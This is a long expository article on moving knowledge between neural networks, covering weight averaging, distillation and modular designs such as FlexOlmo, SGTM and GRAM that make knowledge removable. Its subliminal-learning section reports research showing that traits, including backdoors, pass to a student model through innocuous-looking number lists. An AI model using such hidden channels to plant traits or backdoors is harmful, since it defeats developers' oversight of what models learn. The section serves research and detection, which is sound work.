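A skill can be moved between two models only if they represent inputs in similar ways. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that this similarity grows as models improve. Their *Platonic representation hypothesis* is that different models, even image models and text models, increasingly represent the same things as alike because their training data reflect the same world.

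In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues found evidence for it by translating text embeddings (single vectors that each summarise a text) from one model's space to another's without any matching pairs to learn from. This is like lining up two unlabelled star charts by the pattern of the stars. The translation would be impossible if the two sets of embeddings had no similarity in overall shape.

A high similarity score can be misleading. In a space with 768 dimensions, 100 random vectors are all nearly perpendicular to one another, so two unrelated sets of them have almost the same pattern of distances. A rotation can bring one set quite close to the other, but it wouldn't help with a new input. Researchers therefore need to test a translation on inputs they didn't use to fit it. When Rinaldi and colleagues did this, the similarity between source and target activations was still about four times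 as high as before translation.

The results from stitching and steering favour a weaker version of the hypothesis. Chen and colleagues doubt that good models share every feature, and their mixed results with languages support this. Fodor and Lepore's point about the tiger in the landscape also applies, since a skill may depend on details that the two models don't share.

### Why similar activations don't make weights interchangeable

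Son and colleagues compared two image models of the same width. Corresponding layers scored high on a measure of how similarly the two models position each input relative to other inputs, much like Laakso and Cottrell's comparison of distances. The direct similarity between the models' activation vectors was extremely low until the researchers rotated one set to match the other. The models had similar geometry but used different coordinates, and a model's weights depend on its coordinates. Adding the source model's task vector to the target without translating it lowered the target's accuracy by 8 points.

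Even a good translation of activations misses part of what a weight change does, because later layers in the two models can use the same output differently. This is probably why fitting the output side to gradients helped so much. Inside an MLP layer, a rotation can only transport an update approximately, because ReLU rules out exact rotations. A translation fitted to 100 pictures is also unreliable in directions that those pictures hardly use, and the transported update may act on those directions when the model is given new inputs.

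## Sharing what copies learn, by averaging weights or by teaching through outputs

Identical copies of a model can exchange weight changes without translation, because every neuron and direction has the same role in each copy. Geoffrey Hinton argues in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023) that this gives digital systems a great advantage over brains. Thousands of copies can each study a different dataset and then average their weight changes, so that each copy gains what all of them learned.

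Hinton contrasts digital copies with hardware that learns by exploiting its own physical quirks, such as a brain or a low-power analog chip. The connection strengths this hardware learns would be useless in any other device, so its knowledge is lost when it fails, unless a younger device has learned to mimic its outputs. Hinton calls this kind of education "slow and painful". A 2025 lecture abstract on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page says that averaging weights makes digital copies "millions of times more efficient" than people at sharing information.

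### A trillion bits and a page of text

Hinton's own figures give a rough idea of the difference. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes him as saying that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits each time they average. TeamDay's *Geoffrey Hinton*, a summary of another talk, gives his estimate for a sentence as about 100 bits. A page of 25 sentences then carries 2,500 bits, and one exchange of weights is equivalent to

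$$\frac{10^{12}}{2{,}500} = 400 \text{ million pages}$$

At two minutes a page, reading them would take about 1,500 years without a break.

But most of those trillion bits can't be new knowledge. At the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured, a model with a trillion weights holds 3.6 trillion bits, so a few exchanges would fill it. An update also contains no information beyond the starting weights, the data and any random choices made in training. If a copy has trained on a million tokens of text, that text takes up about 17 million bits even without compression, so sending the update to the other copies takes nearly 60,000 times as much bandwidth as sending the text. Averaging mainly saves the other copies the work of processing the text themselves.

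### Averaging at every step, or every few hundred

Developers already use averaging to train large models on many machines. In ordinary parallel training, $M$ copies start with the same weights $\theta$. Each one computes a gradient $g_m$ on its own batch of data, and all of them take the same step:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} g_m$$

If the batches are the same size, the average of the gradients is the gradient of the average loss. The result is therefore the same as if one machine had processed all the batches together, and the copies stay identical.

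Exchanging a gradient at every step requires very fast connections. *DiLoCo* (2023), short for Distributed Low-Communication training, introduced a looser method for language models. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. Give every copy the same weights, $\theta$.
2. Train each copy separately for $H$ steps, typically several hundred, to reach its own weights $\theta_m$.
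3. Average the changes, $\theta_m - \theta$, over all the copies.
4. Use this average to update $\theta$, usually with momentum (which carries over part of the previous updates), and start again.

With $H = 1$ and plain gradient descent, this is ordinary parallel training. With a single exchange at the end, it amounts to merging finished models.

The two-weight network from earlier shows why copies can't drift apart indefinitely before being averaged. Suppose two copies both start with weights of 2 and 3, which multiply the input by 6, and both learn to multiply it by 12. One doubles its first weight and the other doubles its second. The averaged weights are 3 and 4.5, which multiply the input by 13.5 instead of 12. If each copy had raised the same weight by only 1% before averaging, the result would have been 6.06015 instead of 6.06. The change is 100 times smaller, but the error is 10,000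 times smaller, so it helps to average often.

In practice, language models tolerate a fair amount of drift between copies. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) reports that DiLoCo has matched the perplexity of ordinary parallel training with up to eight copies and hundreds of steps between exchanges, but that researchers have studied performance on actual tasks much less. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that more steps between exchanges make the result worse, because the copies diverge and their average change matches the direction of closely synchronised training less accurately. The acceptable amount of drift therefore depends on how much quality a developer will give up to reduce communication.

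DiLoCo grew out of federated learning, in which phones or other devices train copies of a model on local data and send back only their weight changes. Companies use it when privacy or limited bandwidth prevents them from collecting the data in one place. Google has used it for word suggestions in its phone keyboard, Gboard, so at least one deployed system does pool what separate copies learn in use. Gboard's model is tiny compared with a chatbot's. Copies of a chatbot usually keep their weights fixed while they serve users, so they have no weight changes to average. The company may collect conversations and train a later version on them, but it does this training centrally. When Hinton says that averaging helps chatbots know so much more than any person, he is referring to how companies train them.

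### Teaching through outputs

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Averaging the predictions of many models usually improves accuracy, but running them all takes a lot of computation. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) instead trained a single student on the outputs of a group of models, which significantly improved the speech model of a widely used commercial system.

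For a language model, the student can learn from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. If $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the probabilities that the teacher and student give to token $v$, one common loss is

$$L = -\sum_v p_T(v)\,\log p_S(v)$$

These probabilities carry more information than a written answer. For "The Space Needle is in", a teacher might give "Seattle" a probability of 90% and "Washington" 8%. A student trained on these probabilities learns that "Washington" is also a reasonable answer and "Paris" is not, which it would not learn from the written answer "Seattle" alone.

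Distillation can work where averaging can't because the two models don't need the same width, number of layers or order of neurons. But the student still has to be trained, and it learns only from the teacher's outputs on the training inputs. It may also organise what it learns differently. Kumar and colleagues' trained skull network was in effect a distilled copy of the evolved one, but it lacked the original's orderly internal structure.

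### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

Distillation can also pass on things that nobody intended to teach. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model can acquire another model's favourite animal by training on lists of numbers, an effect they called subliminal learning. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, describe the experiment:

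1. Give a model a system prompt (a standing instruction) such as "You love cats" and have it continue lists of numbers. This model is the teacher.
2. Remove any output that refers to cats.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining examples, without the instruction, and ask for its favourite animal.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeated this with Qwen2.5-7B in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. The original model named cats in 3.1% of its answers, and the student did so in 91.1%. A control student, trained on numbers from a model without the instruction, named them in 2.9%, so fine-tuning on numbers alone does not create the preference.

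A smaller experiment by Cloud and colleagues, which several groups have repeated, uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and a few extra outputs that stand for nothing. The teacher learns to recognise digits using only the ten. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher did and trains only to match the teacher's extra outputs on pictures of random noise, without any digits or labels. In Li and colleagues' version, it still recognised 75.2% of digits, compared with 9.5% for a student that started from different random weights (guessing gets about 10%).

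### Why the same starting weights matter

A network with one adjustable weight, $a$, shows how this works. For an input of 1, its task output is $2a$ and its extra output is $-3a$. The teacher and student both start with $a = 1$. The teacher learns to give a task output of 4, which requires $a = 2$, and this changes its extra output from −3 to −6. To match the −6, the student must set $a$ to 2, so its task output also becomes 4. A student with a different starting point might have an extra output of $3a$. It would match the −6 by setting $a$ to −2, and its task output would be −4.

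Cloud and colleagues proved a more general result. Let $\tau$ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let the matrix $J$ describe how the extra outputs respond to small weight changes. The teacher's extra outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\tau$. One step of gradient descent on half the squared difference changes the student's weights by

$$\Delta = \eta\, J^\top J\,\tau, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \tau \cdot \Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\tau \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

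The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever inputs the student trains on. If the teacher's change was also a single gradient step and both steps are small, the student's step can't raise the teacher's training loss. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher, its $J$ is different and the gap in outputs no longer equals $J\tau$, so the guarantee no longer holds.

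Real training takes many steps. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) ran the digit experiment 100 times with three extra outputs. Students averaged 55.3% accuracy, with individual runs ranging from 26% to 76%. The student's gradient agreed with the gradient for recognising digits on 78% of steps, but only slightly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. When the researchers removed the part of each update that agreed with the digit gradient, accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student learned to match the extra outputs just as well. This is strong evidence that the small agreement, repeated over many steps, transfers the skill.

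### What the numbers contain

In language models, the trait seems to pass from teacher to student as a direction in the activations. Blank and colleagues found that the instruction to love cats acts on the teacher much like a steering vector. The vector makes the model favour cats and slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student trained on those numbers learns a similar vector because it helps predict them, and so the student also comes to favour cats. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it generated the numbers, nearly all the effect disappeared.

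How the numbers change depends on the model. In Blank and colleagues' tests, a steering vector helped a model predict numbers written by a steered copy of itself, but OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting the numbers of another model, Qwen.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested another explanation, that the numbers contain ordinary associations, such as extra nines because cats are said to have nine lives. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken learned associations, but it made the transfer 1.9 times stronger in a Gemma model and 1.3 times stronger in a Llama model. This suggests that much of the signal comes from accidental connections that only models with the same weights share. They found the teacher's steering vector in students of teachers that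 had been steered directly, but not in students of teachers that had been given an instruction. They measured the vector differently from Blank and colleagues, which may explain part of the disagreement.

The effect can also be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained Qwen students on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT. Up to 97.9% of the students' answers mentioned wolves when the test used the same prompt, but at most 1% did with Qwen's usual prompt. Transfer also depended on the size of the LoRA adapter and vanished when they trained all the weights. However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, got transfer when training all the weights of a smaller model, so adapters are not essential.

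### Students with different starting weights

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the teacher and student need the same starting weights. They used versions of Pythia-160M, a small language model, that differed in their random starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. The table shows how often a student trained on a teacher's numbers gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did, and the median gain among successful students.

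| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same trained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same random start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different random start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different random start and data order | 19% | 0.8 |

A shared start is therefore not necessary, but transfer is much weaker without one. Models that shared only their random starting weights, and were then fully pretrained separately, still transferred more than unrelated models. Frankle and colleagues found that image classifiers trained separately from the same random starting weights usually couldn't be averaged, so teaching through outputs may still work when models have drifted too far apart to average.

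Some of the transfer between unrelated models probably doesn't depend on a private code. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher chose each number first. Training on the random numbers kept 40 to 92% of the same-model transfer in Pythia, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo. An unrelated model could also learn from a signal as simple as these frequencies.

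When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of the numbers it generated, the preference transferred between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and pairs with the same starting model had no consistent advantage. But the probabilities include those for animal names, even when the text mentions no animals. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing the animal names eliminated almost all the transfer from Pythia-160M to a larger Pythia, though some transfer remained when teacher and student were the same model. The transfer that does not depend on animal names therefore seems to be the most closely tied to a particular set of weights.

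Subliminal learning can transmit more than preferences. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which students acquired backdoors and the ability to predict the outputs of a small random network. It also shows that researchers can identify an acquired trait from the student's adapter, without seeing the training data, by comparing the weight change with directions for words in the base model. Someone with the base model can therefore detect a trait in the student's weights even if it is invisible in the lists of numbers used for training.

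## Building networks whose knowledge can be separated

Some of the cleanest results so far came from networks whose training had already made them easier to separate into parts. Michaud and colleagues, for example, could prune one skill away from another only after a penalty had concentrated the wanted skill in fewer neurons. Some researchers therefore try to prevent weight entanglement from the start. They restrict which part of a network handles an input, which weights an example can change or how many connections a neuron has, or they store facts outside the main weights. These designs limit freedom that ordinary training uses, so each may reduce performance somewhat.

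### Why an expert is usually not a subject

Many large language models already divide their MLP layers into parts. A *mixture-of-experts* (MoE) layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. If $p_i(x)$ is the router's probability for expert $E_i$, the output is

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} p_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

This saves computation, since a layer with 128 experts may run only eight of them for each token. If, as the name suggests, each expert stored knowledge of one subject, such as medicine or law, an engineer could remove or reuse a subject by deleting or copying its expert.

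Experts in a standard model usually don't divide the work by subject. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) grouped tokens from 12,000 documents by which experts the router favoured. The groups were mostly grammatical, such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. A medical article contains all of these, so it needs experts from across the layer. Training encourages this spread by penalising uneven use of the experts. Developers usually calculate the penalty over a few documents at a time, which pushes the tokens of each document towards different experts. Chindemi and Grewe add that a single expert can contain several entangled functions.

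When Wang and colleagues kept only the 32 most relevant of 128 experts for each subject of a multiple-choice exam, the standard model's score fell by about 10 percentage points. With 16 experts, it fell by about 15.

Their own model, EMO, has the same architecture but one extra training rule. For each document, the router averages its probabilities over all the tokens and selects a pool of experts. It must then choose every token's experts from that pool. The pool's size varies randomly so the model learns to work with subsets of any size. The researchers also balance the experts' workload over many more documents at once. Nobody labels the documents by subject, but the groups that emerge include health, US politics and film reviews. Keeping only 32 experts lowered EMO's performance by about 1 point, and keeping 16 lowered it by about 3.

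This shows that a subject's experts are nearly sufficient when the attention layers and one always-active expert stay on, but not that they are necessary. Wang and colleagues suggest switching off biomedical experts to prevent misuse, but the other experts might still contain a good deal of biological knowledge. Wang and colleagues also describe the full EMO model as matching the standard one, although it scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on four of five sets of tests.

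### Experts trained by different owners

FlexOlmo assigns each expert its subject in advance. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, designed it for organisations that want to contribute to a shared model without handing over their data. It works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary model on public text and give every data owner a copy.
2. Each owner duplicates the MLP layers to make a second expert, then trains only this expert and its row of the router on private data. The public expert and the attention layers stay frozen.
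3. Collect the new experts and stack their router rows into one matrix.
4. To remove an owner's contribution, delete that expert and its row.

Each new expert trains alongside the same frozen public expert. It learns to work with that expert, and therefore to some extent with the other new experts, even though it never trains with them. A version whose experts had not trained this way averaged 38.8 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 46.7 for the normal version.

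The largest FlexOlmo has 37 billion weights and eight experts, including the public one. It averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but left unrelated tasks largely unaffected. No other weights were trained on the news owner's articles, so deleting the expert removes the articles' influence completely, which none of the editing or masking methods can guarantee.

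However, the guarantee covers only the data, and other parts of the model may contain some of the same knowledge. The public model already scored 76.0 on news writing, against 80.7 for the full model, so most of that ability did not come from the news expert. Sharing an expert can also reveal some of its training text. When Shi and colleagues prompted FlexOlmo with the openings of 10,000 documents from its private maths data, its output closely matched the original continuation in 0.7% of cases, compared with 0.1% for the public model.

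To measure how separate training affects performance, the FlexOlmo paper compares a four-expert version with jointly trained MoE models. FlexOlmo averaged 47.8. A jointly trained model scored 46.3 with the same compute, which was enough for only half the data, and 51.5 with all the data and twice the compute. FlexOlmo experts are portable to a limited extent, since they work in a model assembled by someone else, but only if both started from the same public model.

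### Choosing which weights an example can change

Another way to give knowledge a known location is to control which weights each piece of training data updates. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced masking the gradient differently for different data. For example, biology text might update only one small part of the network, while history text updates the rest.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). They trained a language model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. They treated each article according to its label.

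| Training text | Forward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Whole network | Biology weights only |
| A random 10% of other text | Biology weights set to zero | All the others |
| The remaining 90% of other text | Whole network | All |

The second row teaches the rest of the network to manage without the biology weights. After training, the researchers set those weights to zero.

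Leaving biology articles out of the training data instead would still let some biology through, because labels are never perfect and an article about medicine or the environment may contain plenty of it. SGTM is less affected by such mistakes. Once the reserved weights have specialised in biology, unlabelled biology text also mostly changes those weights, an effect called absorption. Shilov and colleagues measured it in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the Spanish weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. This leakage shrank as models grew from 8 to 64 million weights.

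Knowledge that seems to be gone may only be suppressed, so the researchers also retrained the Wikipedia model on biology and counted the steps it needed to catch up with a model that had never lost that knowledge. The SGTM model needed 350 steps, the same as a model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. A model treated with RMU, a method that removes knowledge after training, needed only 50. SGTM made the model slightly worse at other subjects, about as much as cutting its training compute by 5% would.

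Larger models can hold several removable subjects. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added a small extra MLP, or module, for each subject to every layer, a design they call GRAM. In a model with 800 million weights, the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. During training, text on a subject always updates that subject's module but only sometimes updates the shared weights. An operator can then switch on any combination of modules, so four modules give 16 versions of the model from one training run.

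With a module switched off, the model performed about as badly on its subject as a model that had never trained on that text, and it resisted relearning about as well. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the data, GRAM did much better than filtering. On subjects it was supposed to lack, the GRAM model was equivalent to an ordinary model that had completed 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtering. (Even perfect filtering would not bring this figure near zero, since general English helps a model predict text about viruses.)

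The researchers tested GRAM in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. The difference between having a module and lacking it grew with model size, while performance on general text stayed close to that of an ordinary model. This is an encouraging sign that separation may be practical in large models, but the researchers trained the models with 2 and 5 billion weights only once each, and one result for the largest was out of line with the rest. They also don't know whether the separation would survive later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions.

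### Does entanglement make forgetting harder?

Methods like RMU belong to *machine unlearning*, which tries to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Unlearning often damages other knowledge and still leaves the target easy to recover. *RepSelect*, a newer method, is based on the idea that earlier methods fail because they change representations that the wanted and unwanted data share. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) note in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* that simple fine-tuning can bring back concepts that a model had apparently forgotten.

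If sharing causes the damage done by unlearning, a less entangled model should suffer less of it. Earlier evidence was consistent with this but indirect. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) compared different sets of data to forget and found that unlearning was harder when the model represented the set much like the data to keep. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) reports that some methods for removing horses from an image generator also worsen its images of donkeys and zebras. But donkeys resemble horses, so it is hard to tell whether the damage comes from how the model stores knowledge or from the similarity of the animals themselves.

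Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, kept the data and the unlearning methods the same and varied the model. They trained six models, each with 254 million weights, on Wikipedia, using SGTM for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of training steps. They did not delete the biology weights or give the unlearning methods their location. The longer a model was trained with SGTM, the further apart its final activations for biology and for other subjects were, by three measures.

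They then made each model forget biology to the same degree and measured how much worse it became at the subjects it was supposed to keep.

| Unlearning method | What it does | Reduction in damage in the most separated models |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | Raises the error on biology while training on other text | About 4 times |
| RMU | Pushes activations for biology towards random directions | About 4 times |
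| WDR | Trains on other text while moving the weights away from their old values | About 1.3 times |

The result for WDR is weak because the differences between models were within the margin of error. RMU did very little damage in any model, so its fourfold reduction matters less in practice. For WGA, the six models fell into two groups, with little difference among those from 0 to 40% or among those from 60 to 100%, so the experiment is closer to a comparison of two kinds of model than to a smooth scale.

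It is still the most direct evidence that entanglement causes some of the damage. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone. SGTM also concentrates biology in a few weights, which might make unlearning easier even if the activations overlapped as much as before. An engineer may not need to know which explanation is right, since the same training provides both benefits. The distinction matters more for the theory, which concerns entanglement in the weights, while the measured separation is between activations.

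### Networks with almost no connections

Experts and reserved neurons separate broad subjects, but inside they can be as tangled as any other network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to separate much smaller mechanisms by removing most of the connections. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. With so few connections, a neuron can't take part in hundreds of computations, and a concept can't easily spread over hundreds of neurons.

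They trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with every other component fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error. Removing a circuit from an otherwise intact model badly damaged the model's performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

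One circuit uses nine connections to select the single or double quotation mark that closes a piece of text. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. The parts of this circuit have 41 connections in total, so most of those connections serve other purposes, and removing the parts might affect other tasks.

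A circuit this simple lets researchers predict a model's mistakes. To choose between one and two closing brackets, another model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to write one closing bracket instead of two in long lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they use a similar method.

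*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, unlike the weights in ordinary models. Weight-sparse transformers are probably the closest researchers have come to a network whose weights can be read directly.

But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect to build a leading model this way, and have instead begun training sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with small translation layers between the two. In one test, they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely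 to choose the other mark. Used this way, the sparse model is a tool for inspecting the ordinary one, as a transcoder is.

### A library of rank-one parts

Vector Networks, the design that Chindemi and Grewe propose as a remedy for entanglement, never add their components together into one fixed matrix. Pokel and Grewe (2026), in *Learning Compositional Latent Structure with Vector Networks*, give each layer a library of rank-one components, which they call atoms. Each has an input direction $s_i$ and an output direction $u_i$. For every input $x$, the layer searches for a short list of atoms that can rebuild it, by choosing coefficients $g$ that minimise

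$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - Sg \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |g_i| + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h - Ug \rVert^2$$

The columns of $S$ and $U$ are the input and output directions, and $h$ is the output that would best suit the next layer. The middle term favours using few atoms. The layer then passes on $Ug$ (after a nonlinearity in some layers), and learning changes only the atoms with nonzero coefficients.

A Vector Network would split the earlier matrix, which stored the capitals of France and Italy, into two separate atoms, one for Paris and one for Rome. The input (1, 1) for France would switch on only the Paris atom, so a correction to Paris could not affect Rome. The design can also handle crowded directions. If a third atom had the input direction (1, 0), the layer could rebuild (1, 0) from the other two atoms, but their coefficients would add up to 1.41. The third atom would need a coefficient of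 only 1, so the middle term favours it.

This separation requires many weights. In a layer 384 numbers wide, each atom has 768 weights, so the 147,456 weights of an ordinary matrix are enough for only 192 atoms. Giving each of the 23,000 telephone numbers from the earlier capacity example its own atom would take about 120 times as many weights as the matrix has. A Vector Network can therefore avoid overlap between arbitrary facts only by being much larger. It is better suited to knowledge that consists of a few reusable parts.

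Pokel and Grewe tested the Vector Network on problems of this kind. In one, networks learned to predict the motion of five bodies under a single force, such as gravity, drag or a spring, and then had to predict it under several forces at once. The Vector Network made much smaller errors on the combinations than transformers and other standard networks. It also did well at reconstructing overlapping handwritten digits after learning single ones. A transformer was better at reconstructing sums of curves, although the Vector Network was better when part of the curve was hidden.

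Success on these problems may not carry over to language, because forces add up at each moment, which suits a network that works by adding components. The tests measure whether the network can handle new combinations, but they don't show whether one atom corresponds to gravity and another to drag. Chindemi and Grewe say that this is still unknown, and that finding out requires removing or changing individual atoms and checking the effects. The search for coefficients also makes the network much slower than an ordinary one.

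### Moving facts out of the main weights

The capacity problem is less severe if facts have a store of their own. A *memory layer* is a large table of learned keys and values inside the network. The layer turns its input into a query $q$, finds the few keys that match it best, and returns a weighted sum of their values:

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} p_i v_i, \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}(q \cdot k_i)$$

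Comparing a query with millions of keys would be slow, so in 2019 Guillaume Lample and colleagues split each key into two halves. Two lists of 1,000 half-keys can form a million keys, but the search needs only about 2,000 comparisons. In 2024, Vincent-Pierre Berges and colleagues at Meta scaled such tables to 128 billion weights and found they helped most with factual questions.

A lookup involves only a few rows, so an engineer can update those and leave the others alone. In 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts by changing only the rows used much more for those facts than for ordinary text. The model's score on older trivia questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% after ordinary fine-tuning and 71% with a LoRA adapter. These rows still differ from database rows because training determines their contents, one fact may use many rows, and their values have meaning only within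 the network around them.

*Retrieval* stores knowledge as ordinary text outside the network. A search system finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. In 2020, Patrick Lewis and colleagues tested whether replacing the text could update a model's knowledge without changing its weights. They gave the model Wikipedia from either 2016 or 2018 and asked about world leaders who had changed in between. It answered about 70% of the questions correctly when the version matched the year in question, and 12% or less when it didn't.

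Anyone can read, delete or copy a passage in a retrieval database, and any model that reads the language can use it. But if the model also learned a fact from the passage in training, deleting the passage doesn't remove that fact from its weights. Retrieval is also a poor way to share skills, since a textbook on arithmetic is useful only to a model that can already follow it.

### A shared language for machines

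In *QNRs: Toward Language for Intelligent Machines* (2021), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed quasilinguistic neural representations (QNRs), a format between text and weights. A QNR replaces words with vectors, and grammar with a graph that links the vectors, so it can express finer distinctions than a sentence. AI systems would translate human writing into this form, then search, correct and extend a large shared store of it. A system could gain knowledge by reading what another had written, without exchanging weights. This would directly answer Yudkowsky's objection that two AIs form their concepts in different languages.

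One difficulty is drift, because the meaning of a vector in the store depends on the networks that write and read it. If further training rotates a network's internal code by $R$, the network will need $Rv$ where the store still contains $v$. Its developers would have to translate every old entry or keep the code fixed. A fixed code works in FlexOlmo, where all the owners use the same frozen layers, but it would be harder to maintain among competing companies and over many years, as new concepts appear. A translation layer might help, though its small errors could build up as systems copy and revise each other's entries.

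People also can't read a vector the way they read a sentence, so mistakes and deliberate tampering would be harder to notice. Language models have become so good with ordinary text since 2021 that developers have less reason to agree on a new format. A sentence is less precise than a graph of vectors, but its meaning doesn't change when someone retrains a model.

### Comparing the designs

The table compares the designs by what happens when someone removes, isolates or moves a part.

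| Design | Remove a part | Use a part without the others | Move it to another model | Largest scale | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexOlmo | Affects mainly its subject | Needs the shared layers | Works with the same public model | 37 billion weights | Below joint training on all the data |
| EMO | Not shown | Loses 1–3 points | Not shown | 14 billion weights | Up to 1.9 points |
| SGTM and GRAM | Affects mainly its subject | Needs the shared weights | Not shown | 5 billion weights | About 5% of compute for SGTM |
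| Sparse weights | Breaks the task | Works on simple tasks | Not shown | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100–1,000 times the compute |
| Vector Networks | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Small test problems | Slow inference |
| Retrieval | Works unless the weights also hold the fact | Needs a model to read it | Works with any model that reads the text | Whole encyclopedias | Searching and longer prompts |

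Knowledge is easier to keep in the same place across training runs when designers choose the location. In SGTM, biology knowledge will be in the same 64 neurons per layer in every run because the researchers assign it there. In EMO and Vector Networks, training determines what each part does, so someone would have to check whether a second run gives the parts the same roles.

The designs that need less compute separate large subjects, and evidence from 2026 suggests that this sacrifices little performance. Separating small mechanisms inside a network still takes an extremely large amount of compute. The number of subjects seems to matter less. Roland and colleagues trained small GRAM models on children's stories and divided a fixed share of the text among four to 20 removable topics. Whatever the number of topics, the models performed as well on general stories as a normal model trained with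 about 88% of the compute.

Some subjects may be impossible to separate cleanly. Roland and colleagues point out that making vaccines and making biological weapons require some of the same knowledge. A designer can put that knowledge in the shared weights, where it remains available to everyone, or in the removable module, but then switching off the module also takes the knowledge away from people making vaccines.
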